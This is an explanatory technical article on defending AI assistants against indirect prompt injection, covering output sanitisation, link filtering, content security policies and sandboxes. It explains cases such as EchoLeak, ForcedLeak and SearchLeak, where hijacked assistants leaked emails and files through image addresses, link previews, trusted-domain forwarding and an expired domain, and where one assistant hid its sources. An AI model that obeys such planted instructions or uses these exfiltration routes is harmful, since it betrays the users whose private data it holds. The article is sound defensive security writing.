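# Sandboxing, link filtering and output sanitisation as defences against hijacked AI assistants

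## How assistants are hijacked and where these defences act

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to do tasks for a user. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Companies now connect assistants to mailboxes, web browsers, file stores and programming tools. To act, the model issues a tool call, a structured request for ordinary software to do something such as fetch a page or run a command. An assistant with these connections can sort a user's email, but it also reads text from strangers while it has access to the user's private information.

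Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A hijacked assistant follows injected instructions instead of its user's. Developers train models to resist hijacking and screen what the models read, but some attempts still succeed. Three other defences try to limit the damage when that happens. Output sanitisation removes or neutralises dangerous parts of a model's output before another program displays or runs it. A link filter decides whether the assistant may show or open a given web address. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach.

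### One stream of tokens

The security company Preamble found the weakness and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, according to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024). The programmer Simon Willison named it prompt injection later that year. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the assistant supplies the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the assistant reads, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. The victim in this form is the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

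Even a very simple email summariser shows the cause. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes one that the security company Forcepoint built for a laboratory test in August 2026. A script joined each email's headers and body into one string and sent it to a model with a two-sentence instruction to summarise emails. Commercial assistants add more material, including the chat so far and earlier tool results, and often label each part, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

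Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no place for such a division because they only predict the next token.

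Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "should" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. Now suppose an ideal detector has to guess the origin of a piece of text from its internal representation, with trusted and untrusted text equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

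½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9 the best detector still errs 5% of the time. Untrusted text also feeds into the same calculation that produces tool calls, and no finite amount of training can cover every way of writing the same thing. From these steps Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that a mere change of wording or encoding will never alter what the model authorises.

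The overlap is certain for the raw embeddings, but the proof assumes it for the deeper layers, where a token's representation also reflects its surroundings. The theorem also doesn't cover how often attacks work. Its most useful part here may be its list of exceptions, which includes any external mechanism that decides on tool calls without relying on the model's internal state. Link filters and sandboxes can work this way.

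Measured success rates for these attacks vary widely. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly of the late-2025 generation. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, which made their task easier than a real attacker's, but they usually also had to keep the attack out of the assistant's final answer, which made it harder. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that included some older and smaller models, found that an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded when another language model judged the results, and 15.4% under a rule-based check.

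Even the low success rates are only partly reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

Screening incoming content offers limited protection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that effective attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, so filtering them is close to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One email attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked half the time in testing. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, describes a later Forcepoint study in which a forged email thread changed the summary without hidden text or wording that resembled a command.

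### Borrowed authority and the way out

"Confused deputy" is an older term in computer security for a program that misuses its powers on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it could not state whose authority it was using for which file.

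Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate token for each file, which both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. The user could not have supplied a token for the billing file. An assistant reading email is in the compiler's position because it has its user's access to the mailbox and a stranger's words in its input. But the remedy does not transfer neatly, because the model has already blended the two by the time it requests an action. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. If this rule were applied literally, a mailbox assistant would lose its right to read the rest of the mailbox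 as soon as it opened a message from a stranger, which would be safe but would make the product much less useful.

A more workable test, from Willison's (2025) *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is whether an assistant combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an assistant with all three into sending private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, however thoroughly the attacker has misled the model.

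For a mailbox assistant, the ability to send data out is fairly clearly the one to remove. Without private data the assistant has nothing to summarise, and keeping out untrusted content would mean blocking email from strangers, since anyone who knows the address can write. But a summary rarely requires contact with an unknown website. Willison considers the ability to send data out "generally the easiest" of the three to remove, and he observes that vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by closing the particular route involved. It can still be hard, because any tool that can request a page, load an image or offer a link is a potential route, and a designer has to find them all.

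### How a web address carries data

Loading an image hardly looks like sending a message, so it helps to see what a request contains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives a harmless placeholder:

`attacker.example/collect?data=<something private>`

The part of a web address before the first slash identifies the site. Everything after it is text that the requesting software passes to that site, and the part after the question mark can hold almost anything, such as an email address or the title of a document. Websites routinely log the addresses that visitors request, so the site's owner only needs to read the log to obtain this text. This works even if the page does not exist, and regardless of what the site returns.

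Software often requests web addresses without a click, to show an embedded picture or preview a link, and the user may not notice. A hijacked assistant that can trigger one such request can leak whatever data fits in the address.

### A hostile email at three checkpoints

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The mailbox holds invoices, a reminder about a contract deadline, confidential correspondence and an email from an attacker. The assistant reads them all, including the attacker's instructions to collect details from the other messages and send them out. If the injection works, the details can leave through the answer on the manager's screen, a link the assistant opens, or a command it runs.

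Attackers already send emails of this sort. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which the same email carried both a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

**The displayed answer.** The model writes its answer as text with formatting marks, which the email application turns into a page with headings, links and pictures. If the answer includes a picture from an outside site, the manager's software requests it as soon as the answer appears, sending the stolen details in the picture's address. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found this flaw, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also involved it.

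Output sanitisation acts here, by removing the picture or turning it into plain text. A web page can back this up with a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules telling the browser which sites it may load images, scripts and other resources from. Both defences depend on correctly judging which sites are harmless. In January 2026, Willison recounted how the assistant in Superhuman, an email application, could leak the contents of dozens of sensitive emails when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. Superhuman's CSP allowed images from a Google domain on the assumption that the domain could only supply content, but forms on that domain could also store what they received. Superhuman issued a fix.

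Sanitisation cleans only the assistant's answer. If the assistant opened a web page while preparing the summary, it sent that request before there was an answer to clean.

**The opened link.** The assistant requests a page through a tool call, perhaps to look up a supplier mentioned in one of the emails. A link filter checks the address before the request goes out. The filter may use an allow-list, which permits only listed sites, or a provenance rule, which permits an address based on where it came from, such as the user's own message. Both are meant to stop the assistant from opening an address it has just assembled from the manager's correspondence.

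The filter checks only the address, not the content that comes back. OpenAI acknowledges that its link check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A permitted page can therefore inject new instructions into the assistant. The filter also cannot check requests that bypass it.

**The executed command.** The manager might also want a total of the attached invoices, so the assistant writes and runs a short program to add them up. A program can read files, start other programs and open its own network connections, which a filter on the page-fetching tool does not check. The sandbox therefore has to limit the program. It can give the program access to the invoices but no other files, and it can restrict egress, the network traffic leaving the system, to a few destinations or none.

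A sandbox enforces permissions regardless of what the manager wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that sandboxing controls whether an assistant has access to information, but not what the assistant does with it afterwards. A program that is allowed to read the invoices and contact an outside service can send the invoices to that service. A sandbox around the program also doesn't cover the request for the picture in the displayed answer, because the manager's browser makes that request from outside the sandbox.

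### A false summary passes all three

An attacker may not need to take anything out of the mailbox. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that injected text could make a model give arbitrarily wrong summaries of emails. In Gibney's laboratory test, the hostile email contained text that the recipient could not see, and all ten summaries of it repeated the attacker's false invoice amount and date. The false amount was more than five times the real one, and no summary gave any hint of a contradiction. The summariser had no safeguards, and the test used one model and one message, with the model's randomness set to zero. The ten successes were therefore close to one success repeated, and are weak evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere. They do show that it can work without a suspicious link, picture or command.

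Output sanitisation would have passed those summaries, because a wrong number is ordinary text. A link filter and a sandbox would have had nothing to examine.

Some harmful actions are also within an assistant's normal permissions. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a user asked about urgent email, and the hijacked assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary. An assistant that manages a mailbox has to be able to mark messages as read. Mascellino describes a costlier possibility from Barracuda, in which concealed text in an invoice email tells the summarising assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The employee who acts on that task sends the money personally, so Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier records.

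## Cleaning the assistant's answer before it is displayed

Output sanitisation can act at more than one of the steps an answer goes through between the model and the office manager's screen.

### From text to screen

Chat assistants commonly write in Markdown, a way of formatting text with ordinary punctuation. Two asterisks on either side of a word make it bold, for example. The Markdown for a picture starts with an exclamation mark, and the Markdown for a link does not:

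```
![Team photo](https://example.com/team.png)
[Team page](https://example.com/team)
```

The application runs this text through a parser, which works out which characters are formatting and which are content. It then writes the result as HTML, the language of web pages:

```
<img src="https://example.com/team.png" alt="Team photo">
<a href="https://example.com/team">Team page</a>
```

Finally, the browser draws the page. It can draw the link immediately because the HTML already contains its text, and it doesn't need the address until someone clicks. For the picture, the HTML contains only an address and a short description, so the browser has to request the file before it can draw the picture. Browsers normally do this automatically.

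Rehberger found that injected text could make the model in Generative AI Studio, part of Google's Vertex AI cloud service, output an image whose address contained the current conversation. He describes the problem in *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red. Google confirmed it 22 minutes after he reported it, and stopped the product from turning links and images into HTML.

A link can carry the same data, but the attacker has to persuade the user to click it. Markdown makes this easier because a link's text need not match its address. In December 2023 Rehberger reported that Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, could display a link that looked like a sign-in prompt, with information from the chat in its address.

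### What to remove, and what the user loses

Web developers have long dealt with untrusted text by escaping it, or replacing the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. For example, `<`, which opens a tag, becomes `&lt;`, so the reader sees the text of the tag instead of its effect. If an application only escapes the answer, no picture can load, but the user sees raw asterisks, and tables appear as rows of text separated by vertical bars.

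If the application escapes the answer and then converts the Markdown, the formatting comes back, and so do Markdown images. Escaping also leaves some dangerous addresses intact. The documentation of nr-llm, an extension that connects the website system TYPO3 to language models, warns about link addresses that begin with `javascript:`, which run code in the current page instead of opening a new one. It tells developers to accept only ordinary web addresses and paths within the same site. The extension shows any HTML the model has written in a locked-down frame, a part of the page where the browser does not run scripts. Browsers still load pictures inside such frames, so a frame cannot replace image blocking.

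A stricter method is an allow-list of HTML elements. The sanitiser might keep paragraphs, headings, lists and tables and discard everything else. It also has to check the attributes of each element it keeps, because those can contain addresses. A list of forbidden elements would require the designer to foresee every way of loading something from another site. An allow-list avoids this problem, but the user loses whatever the designer left out, which might include charts or mathematical notation.

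Amazon had in effect treated links in Amazon Q for Business as safe to show because the user decides whether to click. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*, the company then replaced addresses in answers with "[URL not displayed]" and deployed the change worldwide 25 days after Rehberger's report. Microsoft 365 Chat was already showing a similar notice. Removing addresses is effective, but users of a workplace assistant may need links to find the documents behind an answer.

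GitHub concentrated on images. Its assistant for programmers, Copilot Chat, rendered any image the model wrote, on the assumption that the model's output was trustworthy. An attacker could therefore use instructions hidden in a source file to send out earlier parts of the conversation. Rehberger reported this in February 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix in June. Willison wrote in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that the fix blocked images from untrusted domains, but Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* that the assistant no longer seemed to render Markdown images at all. GitHub's summary of a Copilot report, reproduced in Vulners' *GitHub*, mentions allowing images only from trusted domains and showing a warning before links open. If the summary concerns the same flaw, it is consistent with Willison's account.

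GitHub later stopped relying on trusted domains. In June 2025 a researcher found that Copilot Chat could leak source code and secrets from private projects through GitHub's own infrastructure, which the page's CSP trusted. GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*. That seems a good choice for a programming assistant, which rarely needs to show images, and it means GitHub no longer has to judge which sites are harmless.

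Links are harder to give up. An application that keeps them can display the full address, which gives the user a chance to notice private details in it. But long addresses clutter an answer, and many legitimate ones contain strings of letters and numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Another option is a confirmation page. Google Colab, a service for writing and running code, sends clickable links through a Google address that shows the destination and asks the user to confirm. Rehberger found that Colab made an exception for Google's own domains, as Embrace The Red reports, so a link to a stranger's Google Meet call could open without a warning. Confirmation pages also add a click each time, and people who see the same warning every day tend to stop reading it.

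Displaying the address helps only if the user can see all of it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in computer text, includes characters that most programs don't visibly display. One group, the Tag characters, is invisible to people but readable to some models. Anthropic's models are known to interpret them, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. Tag characters can hide instructions in what an assistant reads and data in a link that it writes. A sanitiser can strip them from both the input and the output. But some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling relies on one, many emoji need another to join their parts, and the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain Tag characters. A sanitiser that doesn't recognise these uses will damage some text.

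### Gemini's sanitiser

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a sanitiser in Gemini that does not render images with outside addresses. Google concluded that the image route in EchoLeak did not apply to Gemini. Gemini also checks links using a system based on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites. If a link in an email looks unsafe, Gemini's summary replaces it with the words "suspicious link removed".

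Gemini's rule for images is much stronger than its rule for links. It blocks every external image but checks links individually. Safe Browsing may not flag a new site that has never hosted malware, even though the site can collect data. Checkmarx, a software security company, found that Gemini blocked the images but that clickable links could still carry data out. Google told the company that a fix was not feasible. The Checkmarx report is undated, so the link check may have changed since.

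By April 2026 Google had made web address cleaning part of a central policy engine. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, classes it as a deterministic defence, meaning it follows fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Google's staff can block a newly discovered pattern by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model but only works against attacks that someone has already discovered. Google measures its defences by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence switched on and then off. Gavish publishes no success rates from these tests, so it is hard to say how much the sanitiser contributes.

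Some outside evidence comes from the security company Tenable, whose researchers saw Gemini redirect links through a Google address and cut suspicious answers short. They then looked for a route that did not depend on the displayed answer and found one in Gemini's browsing tool. Google has since fixed that flaw. Their work suggests that the output measures were effective enough to make another route worth finding.

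This caution can leave users without an answer. Google warns on its help pages that Gemini may exclude malicious material from a response or decline to respond at all. It gives the example of a request to summarise several emails, one of which is malicious. If Gemini declined that request, the user would get no summary of the harmless emails either.

### Databases, shells and terminals

Escaping `<` protects a browser because that character opens an HTML tag. Other characters have special meanings in other programs, so text that is safe on a web page may be dangerous elsewhere.

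In a database command, a quotation mark can end a piece of text early. Parameterised queries prevent this when the model supplies only a value, but they cannot help if the model writes the whole command. In that case the developer has to limit the database account's permissions, for instance to read-only access to certain tables.

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, treats some punctuation as a boundary between commands. To prevent the model's text from being interpreted this way, applications usually start a fixed program directly, without a shell, and pass it the text as a single item. A terminal, the window that displays the shell's text, responds to control characters that move the cursor or erase part of the screen. Unless the application removes these characters from the model's output, the user may not see everything the model wrote.

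A flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the terminal, depended on a similar mismatch. Users approve commands before they run, assuming that the screen shows the whole command. The security company Tracebit found that injected text in a licence file could make the assistant run a command while showing the user only a harmless part of it. The hidden part could send out environment variables, settings where developers often store passwords and keys. According to SC Media, Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June 2025 and Google released a fixed version on 25 July.

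### When two programs read the same text differently

A sanitiser has to predict how the display program will handle a piece of text, and the prediction can be wrong if the two use different parsers. Browsers make this more likely because they are built to cope with badly written pages. When a tag is incomplete or out of place, the browser still interprets it, and may do so differently from the sanitiser.

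The mismatch can also be as simple as an overlooked format. Rehberger had reported that Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, leaked data through Markdown images. He later tested it again and found that HTML images worked too, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*. The protection covered only Markdown images, so the browser still loaded other kinds, and their addresses could carry data from the user's session. He suspected that the HTML route might have existed all along, because the site had no CSP to block it. Google fixed the flaw quickly.

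The remedy is to clean the answer as late as possible. The application can convert the Markdown first, apply its allow-list to the resulting structure, and build the page from that same structure. If it cleans the Markdown before converting it, the conversion may create something the sanitiser never checked. Any step that rewrites the page after cleaning, such as turning plain addresses into links, causes the same problem.

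### When the answer appears before the cleaning finishes

Models take time to write an answer, so most chat applications stream it, showing each piece as it arrives. If the sanitiser runs only once the answer is complete, the browser will already have displayed the unsanitised version.

Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which lets employees search their company's emails, meetings and files, had this flaw. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search query, which Copilot followed as instructions. It searched the employee's mailbox and wrote an answer that included an image whose address contained the stolen text.

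Microsoft had anticipated dangerous HTML in answers, so the application wrapped each answer in a code block, which makes the browser show HTML as text. But it added the code block only after Copilot had finished writing. While the answer was streaming, the browser received the raw HTML and requested the image as soon as the tag arrived. A CSP should then have blocked the request, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that could forward them to an outside site.

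The demonstration took the title of an email, which can be enough to expose a security code. Varonis says the attack could also reach meeting details and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. Microsoft has patched the flaw, which the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2026-42824. The company rated the flaw critical on its own scale, as The Next Web reported, but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scoring system. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the difference to the need for a click, which Microsoft treated as a mitigating factor and the database did not count.

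Varonis advises developers to treat streamed output as untrusted and to sanitise it when displaying it. An application can clean each piece before adding it to the page, but the sanitiser then needs to hold back incomplete elements, since a tag may arrive in several fragments. The application could also stream the answer as plain text and add the formatting at the end, though users would see asterisks for a few seconds. Waiting for the whole answer is the simplest method, but users would probably like it least.

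### Every place where output appears

These measures protect only one window. An assistant's output may also appear in a messaging app, an email or another product from the same company, each of which has its own display program.

Gemini in Google Workspace blocks outside images, but Antigravity, Google's programming environment built around Gemini, displayed them in its chat. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google had answered a report about this by calling it intended behaviour. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described an attack in June 2026 that still relied on images in Antigravity's chat. The assistant can read environment variables through the terminal, so any passwords or keys in them were at risk.

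Link previews in messaging apps can also leak data. When a person or a program posts a link in the workplace app Slack, Slack by default visits the page and shows a preview beneath the message. If a hijacked assistant posts a link with private data in its address, this visit sends the data to the linked site without anyone clicking. Removing images from the assistant's answer but keeping links is therefore not enough. The request comes from Slack's servers, so rules in the user's browser cannot stop it either.

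Developers can turn link previews off. In Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Rehberger points to two settings that a program can attach to each message it posts to Slack, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`. If both are false, Slack doesn't preview the links. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, could leak data through previews by default when people used it through the messaging app Telegram. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* recommends setting `linkPreview` to false in the Telegram part of OpenClaw's configuration file. After that change, PromptArmor's test site no longer received the data. Users lose only the thumbnail and title, but someone has to know that the setting exists. PromptArmor would like messaging companies to offer it for individual chats and channels, so that people could keep previews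 elsewhere.

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* drew attention to another place where an assistant's output is displayed, the user's own inbox. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork, an assistant that acts across a user's Microsoft 365 account, asks permission before sending an email or posting a message in Teams, the company's chat application. PromptArmor explains that Cowork skipped this step when the recipient was the user, and users had no setting to change that. These messages could contain external images, which Teams requested when the user opened the message. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack in Teams and says that Outlook can trigger such requests too.

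The attack could expose entire files, even though a web address can hold only a limited amount of text. Cowork can obtain download links that anyone can use without logging in. The hijacked assistant put these links into the image addresses, and the attacker could then download the files. Cowork's record of its actions did not show the content of the message, so a user who checked the record would have found nothing odd.

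PromptArmor placed the injection in a skill, a file of reusable instructions that a user might find online and upload. Five of the file's 81 lines were malicious. The attack succeeded in all five trials, and it also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork was using. These results show that the attack was possible, but five trials are too few to establish its success rate. An attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in 20.

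Cleaning the answer shown in the chat window would not have helped, because the assistant sent the dangerous text through its messaging tool. That tool needs its own sanitiser, which could remove outside images from anything the assistant writes. PromptArmor presented the problem as a risk of the product's design and did not report a fix. It suggested that administrators limit which files each user can reach, and described a SharePoint policy that blocks downloads. Under that policy, people can view the protected files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel.

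## Restricting which sites a displayed answer can contact

In May 2023 Microsoft fixed a leak in Bing Chat, its AI search chatbot, by limiting which sites could supply images to the page. When a user asked about a web page, a comment or advertisement on it could hijack the chatbot and make it send out private text from the page and the conversation in an image address. Rehberger reported the leak on 8 April. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* that his tests stopped working after the fix, at least partly because of a new CSP that allowed images from four Bing domains. He gives the May date in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, though Microsoft did not tell him about the fix until 15 June.

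A sanitiser has to recognise every dangerous element in an answer. A content security policy (CSP) applies later, when the browser is about to request a file, so it doesn't matter how the model wrote the address.

### How the browser applies the rules

When a browser asks for a web page, the server sends the page along with headers, lines of information that the browser reads but doesn't display. A CSP is usually one of these headers. A short one could look like this:

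```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example.com
```

Each rule names a type of resource and lists the permitted sources. The `img-src` rule allows images from `images.example.com` and from the site that sent the page, written as `'self'`. The `default-src` rule covers types of resource without their own rule, such as fonts and scripts, and here it allows them only from the page's own site.

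When a hijacked assistant writes an answer containing an image from `attacker.example`, the browser checks the image's address against the `img-src` list, finds no match and doesn't contact the attacker's server. The user sees a broken image. If a permitted site redirects the request, the browser checks the new address too.

An entry can also contain an asterisk. For example, `https://*.example.com` allows every subdomain of `example.com`. This is convenient for a company with many servers, but it also allows any subdomain added later, whatever it hosts.

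The server sends the CSP header, so injected instructions cannot loosen it. The header is also public, so researchers and attackers can both inspect it for weak entries. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger contrasts this with ChatGPT's internal check on images, whose exact rules outsiders could not see.

### Requests outside the policy

These rules restrict what a page loads but not where the user goes by clicking, so a link disguised as a sign-in prompt can still carry data out of a page with a very strict image rule.

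The policy also does not cover an assistant's tools. Superhuman's email assistant could fetch web pages to answer questions on topics such as the news. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that a hijacked assistant could use this feature to open an address containing text from the user's inbox. The page's image rules did not block this, because the assistant was not loading an image into the page.

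Requests made by servers are harder to detect. When a browser asks a permitted site for an image, that site's server may contact a third site to get it, and the browser can detect only its own request. Dolev Taler of Varonis, quoted by ThreatCluster, calls the browser's CSP "irrelevant for server-side requests". Many ordinary features rely on such requests, including link previews and some kinds of image search.

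### EchoLeak's four defences

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a good test of layered defences because Microsoft 365 Copilot had several, and researchers at the AI security company Aim Security got past all of them. Only employees can use their company's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. When the employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and chats for relevant material, and it may retrieve a stranger's email along with confidential documents.

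Microsoft's first defence was a classifier, a program meant to detect prompt injections and keep them from reaching the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the researchers' email got past it by reading like a request to its human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples for such classifiers, but more examples might not have been enough, because many legitimate business emails also tell their recipients what to do.

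Next, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. However, Markdown has more than one way to write links and images, and the filter missed some of each. The researchers could therefore get a link into the answer, but an employee would have had to click it.

An image from the researchers' site would have loaded without a click, but the browser blocked it under the CSP because the site was not on Microsoft's list of allowed sites.

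The researchers searched the list, which Ravia reproduces, for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address on request. The list had 43 entries, 14 of them duplicates, and 11 of the 29 distinct entries covered every subdomain of a site. The researchers found a suitable service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Another, in Teams, didn't require the employee to accept anything. The browser sent the image request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed the stolen data on to the outside site. Microsoft had treated its own domains as if they only supplied images, but this one could also forward requests.

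As another safeguard, Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which could have alerted the employee to the strange email. But the model also writes those references, and the email contained an instruction not to cite it.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, the material available to the model when it wrote the answer. That included the chat history and any emails or files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because nobody had to open the email or follow a link. An employee still had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email.

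### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft tried to fix it in April, then found related problems in May. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw like this. He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

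Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks "Exploited" as "No". No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders cannot check Microsoft's records.

The public accounts give few details of what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from content arriving from outside. They also mention reports of an option to keep outside communications out of some answers. That option would stop an attacker's email from reaching the model alongside confidential files, but Copilot would also ignore useful emails from customers and suppliers.

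Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against each step of the attack. They expect that a strict CSP or an allow-list of addresses would stop the automatic leak, but that labels on untrusted text or limits on the answer's format would not. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, so these ratings are judgements from public information.

One favoured defence is a signed media proxy. The page loads every outside image through the company's own server, which fetches an image only if its address carries a valid, unexpired signature. An address made up by a hijacked model would have no valid signature. This works only if the application signs only images it has chosen itself. If it signed every address in the model's answer, the proxy would itself forward stolen data.

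### What the layers were worth

Multiplying the failure rates of several defences understates the risk from an attacker who can practise. Four defences that each stopped nine attempts in ten would let through one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months taking Copilot apart. At each stage they could see what had stopped them and work on that defence alone. A gap in a fixed rule, such as a CSP entry, also works for every later attempt until someone closes it.

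The layers were still useful. An attack that might have taken an afternoon took specialists months, and to get past the CSP they had to find a flaw in a second Microsoft product. But an attacker targeting a large company might consider three months of work worthwhile.

SearchLeak, the 2026 attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, got past the CSP in much the same way. The permitted service was Bing's image search, according to Varonis. Bing's domains were already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but checking every listed service for the same behaviour might have revealed the Bing route a year earlier.

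### A domain for five dollars

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and potential customers (leads), and Salesforce's Agentforce assistants can search those records. Many companies also put a Salesforce form on their website, which adds whatever a visitor types to the records. In July 2025 the security company Noma found that a visitor could use the form to plant instructions, which Agentforce followed when an employee later asked about that lead.

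*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's report, which includes the page's content security policy. The policy limited images to 22 domain entries. One of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then treated Noma's server as a permitted source of images, and the hijacked assistant sent it the email addresses of other leads. Noma calls this attack ForcedLeak and warns that it could also have exposed sales plans and internal communications.

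Salesforce had assumed that a domain it once trusted would keep the same owner. The browser cannot detect a change of owner because a Content Security Policy (CSP) identifies sites only by name. Letting a domain lapse while it was still on the list was worse than never listing it, since anyone could then buy a trusted address.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce secured the domain again and stopped its AI agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

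### A form on a trusted site

Superhuman's CSP trusted the Google Docs domain, which also hosts Google Forms. A request to a form's address can submit a response to the form, so when the user's browser tried to load such an address as an image, it sent the user's emails to the attacker's form. In PromptArmor's tests, a single answer from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The user did not have to open the malicious message.

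Superhuman fixed the problem much faster than Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak. PromptArmor reported it on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday, released a first patch on Tuesday, and released patches for other parts of the product on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further findings in January, and Superhuman patched those a day before the disclosure on 12 January 2026. The comparison is not entirely fair to Microsoft, because Superhuman is a much smaller company with fewer products to coordinate. Still, switching a feature off protects users quickly while engineers work out a proper repair.

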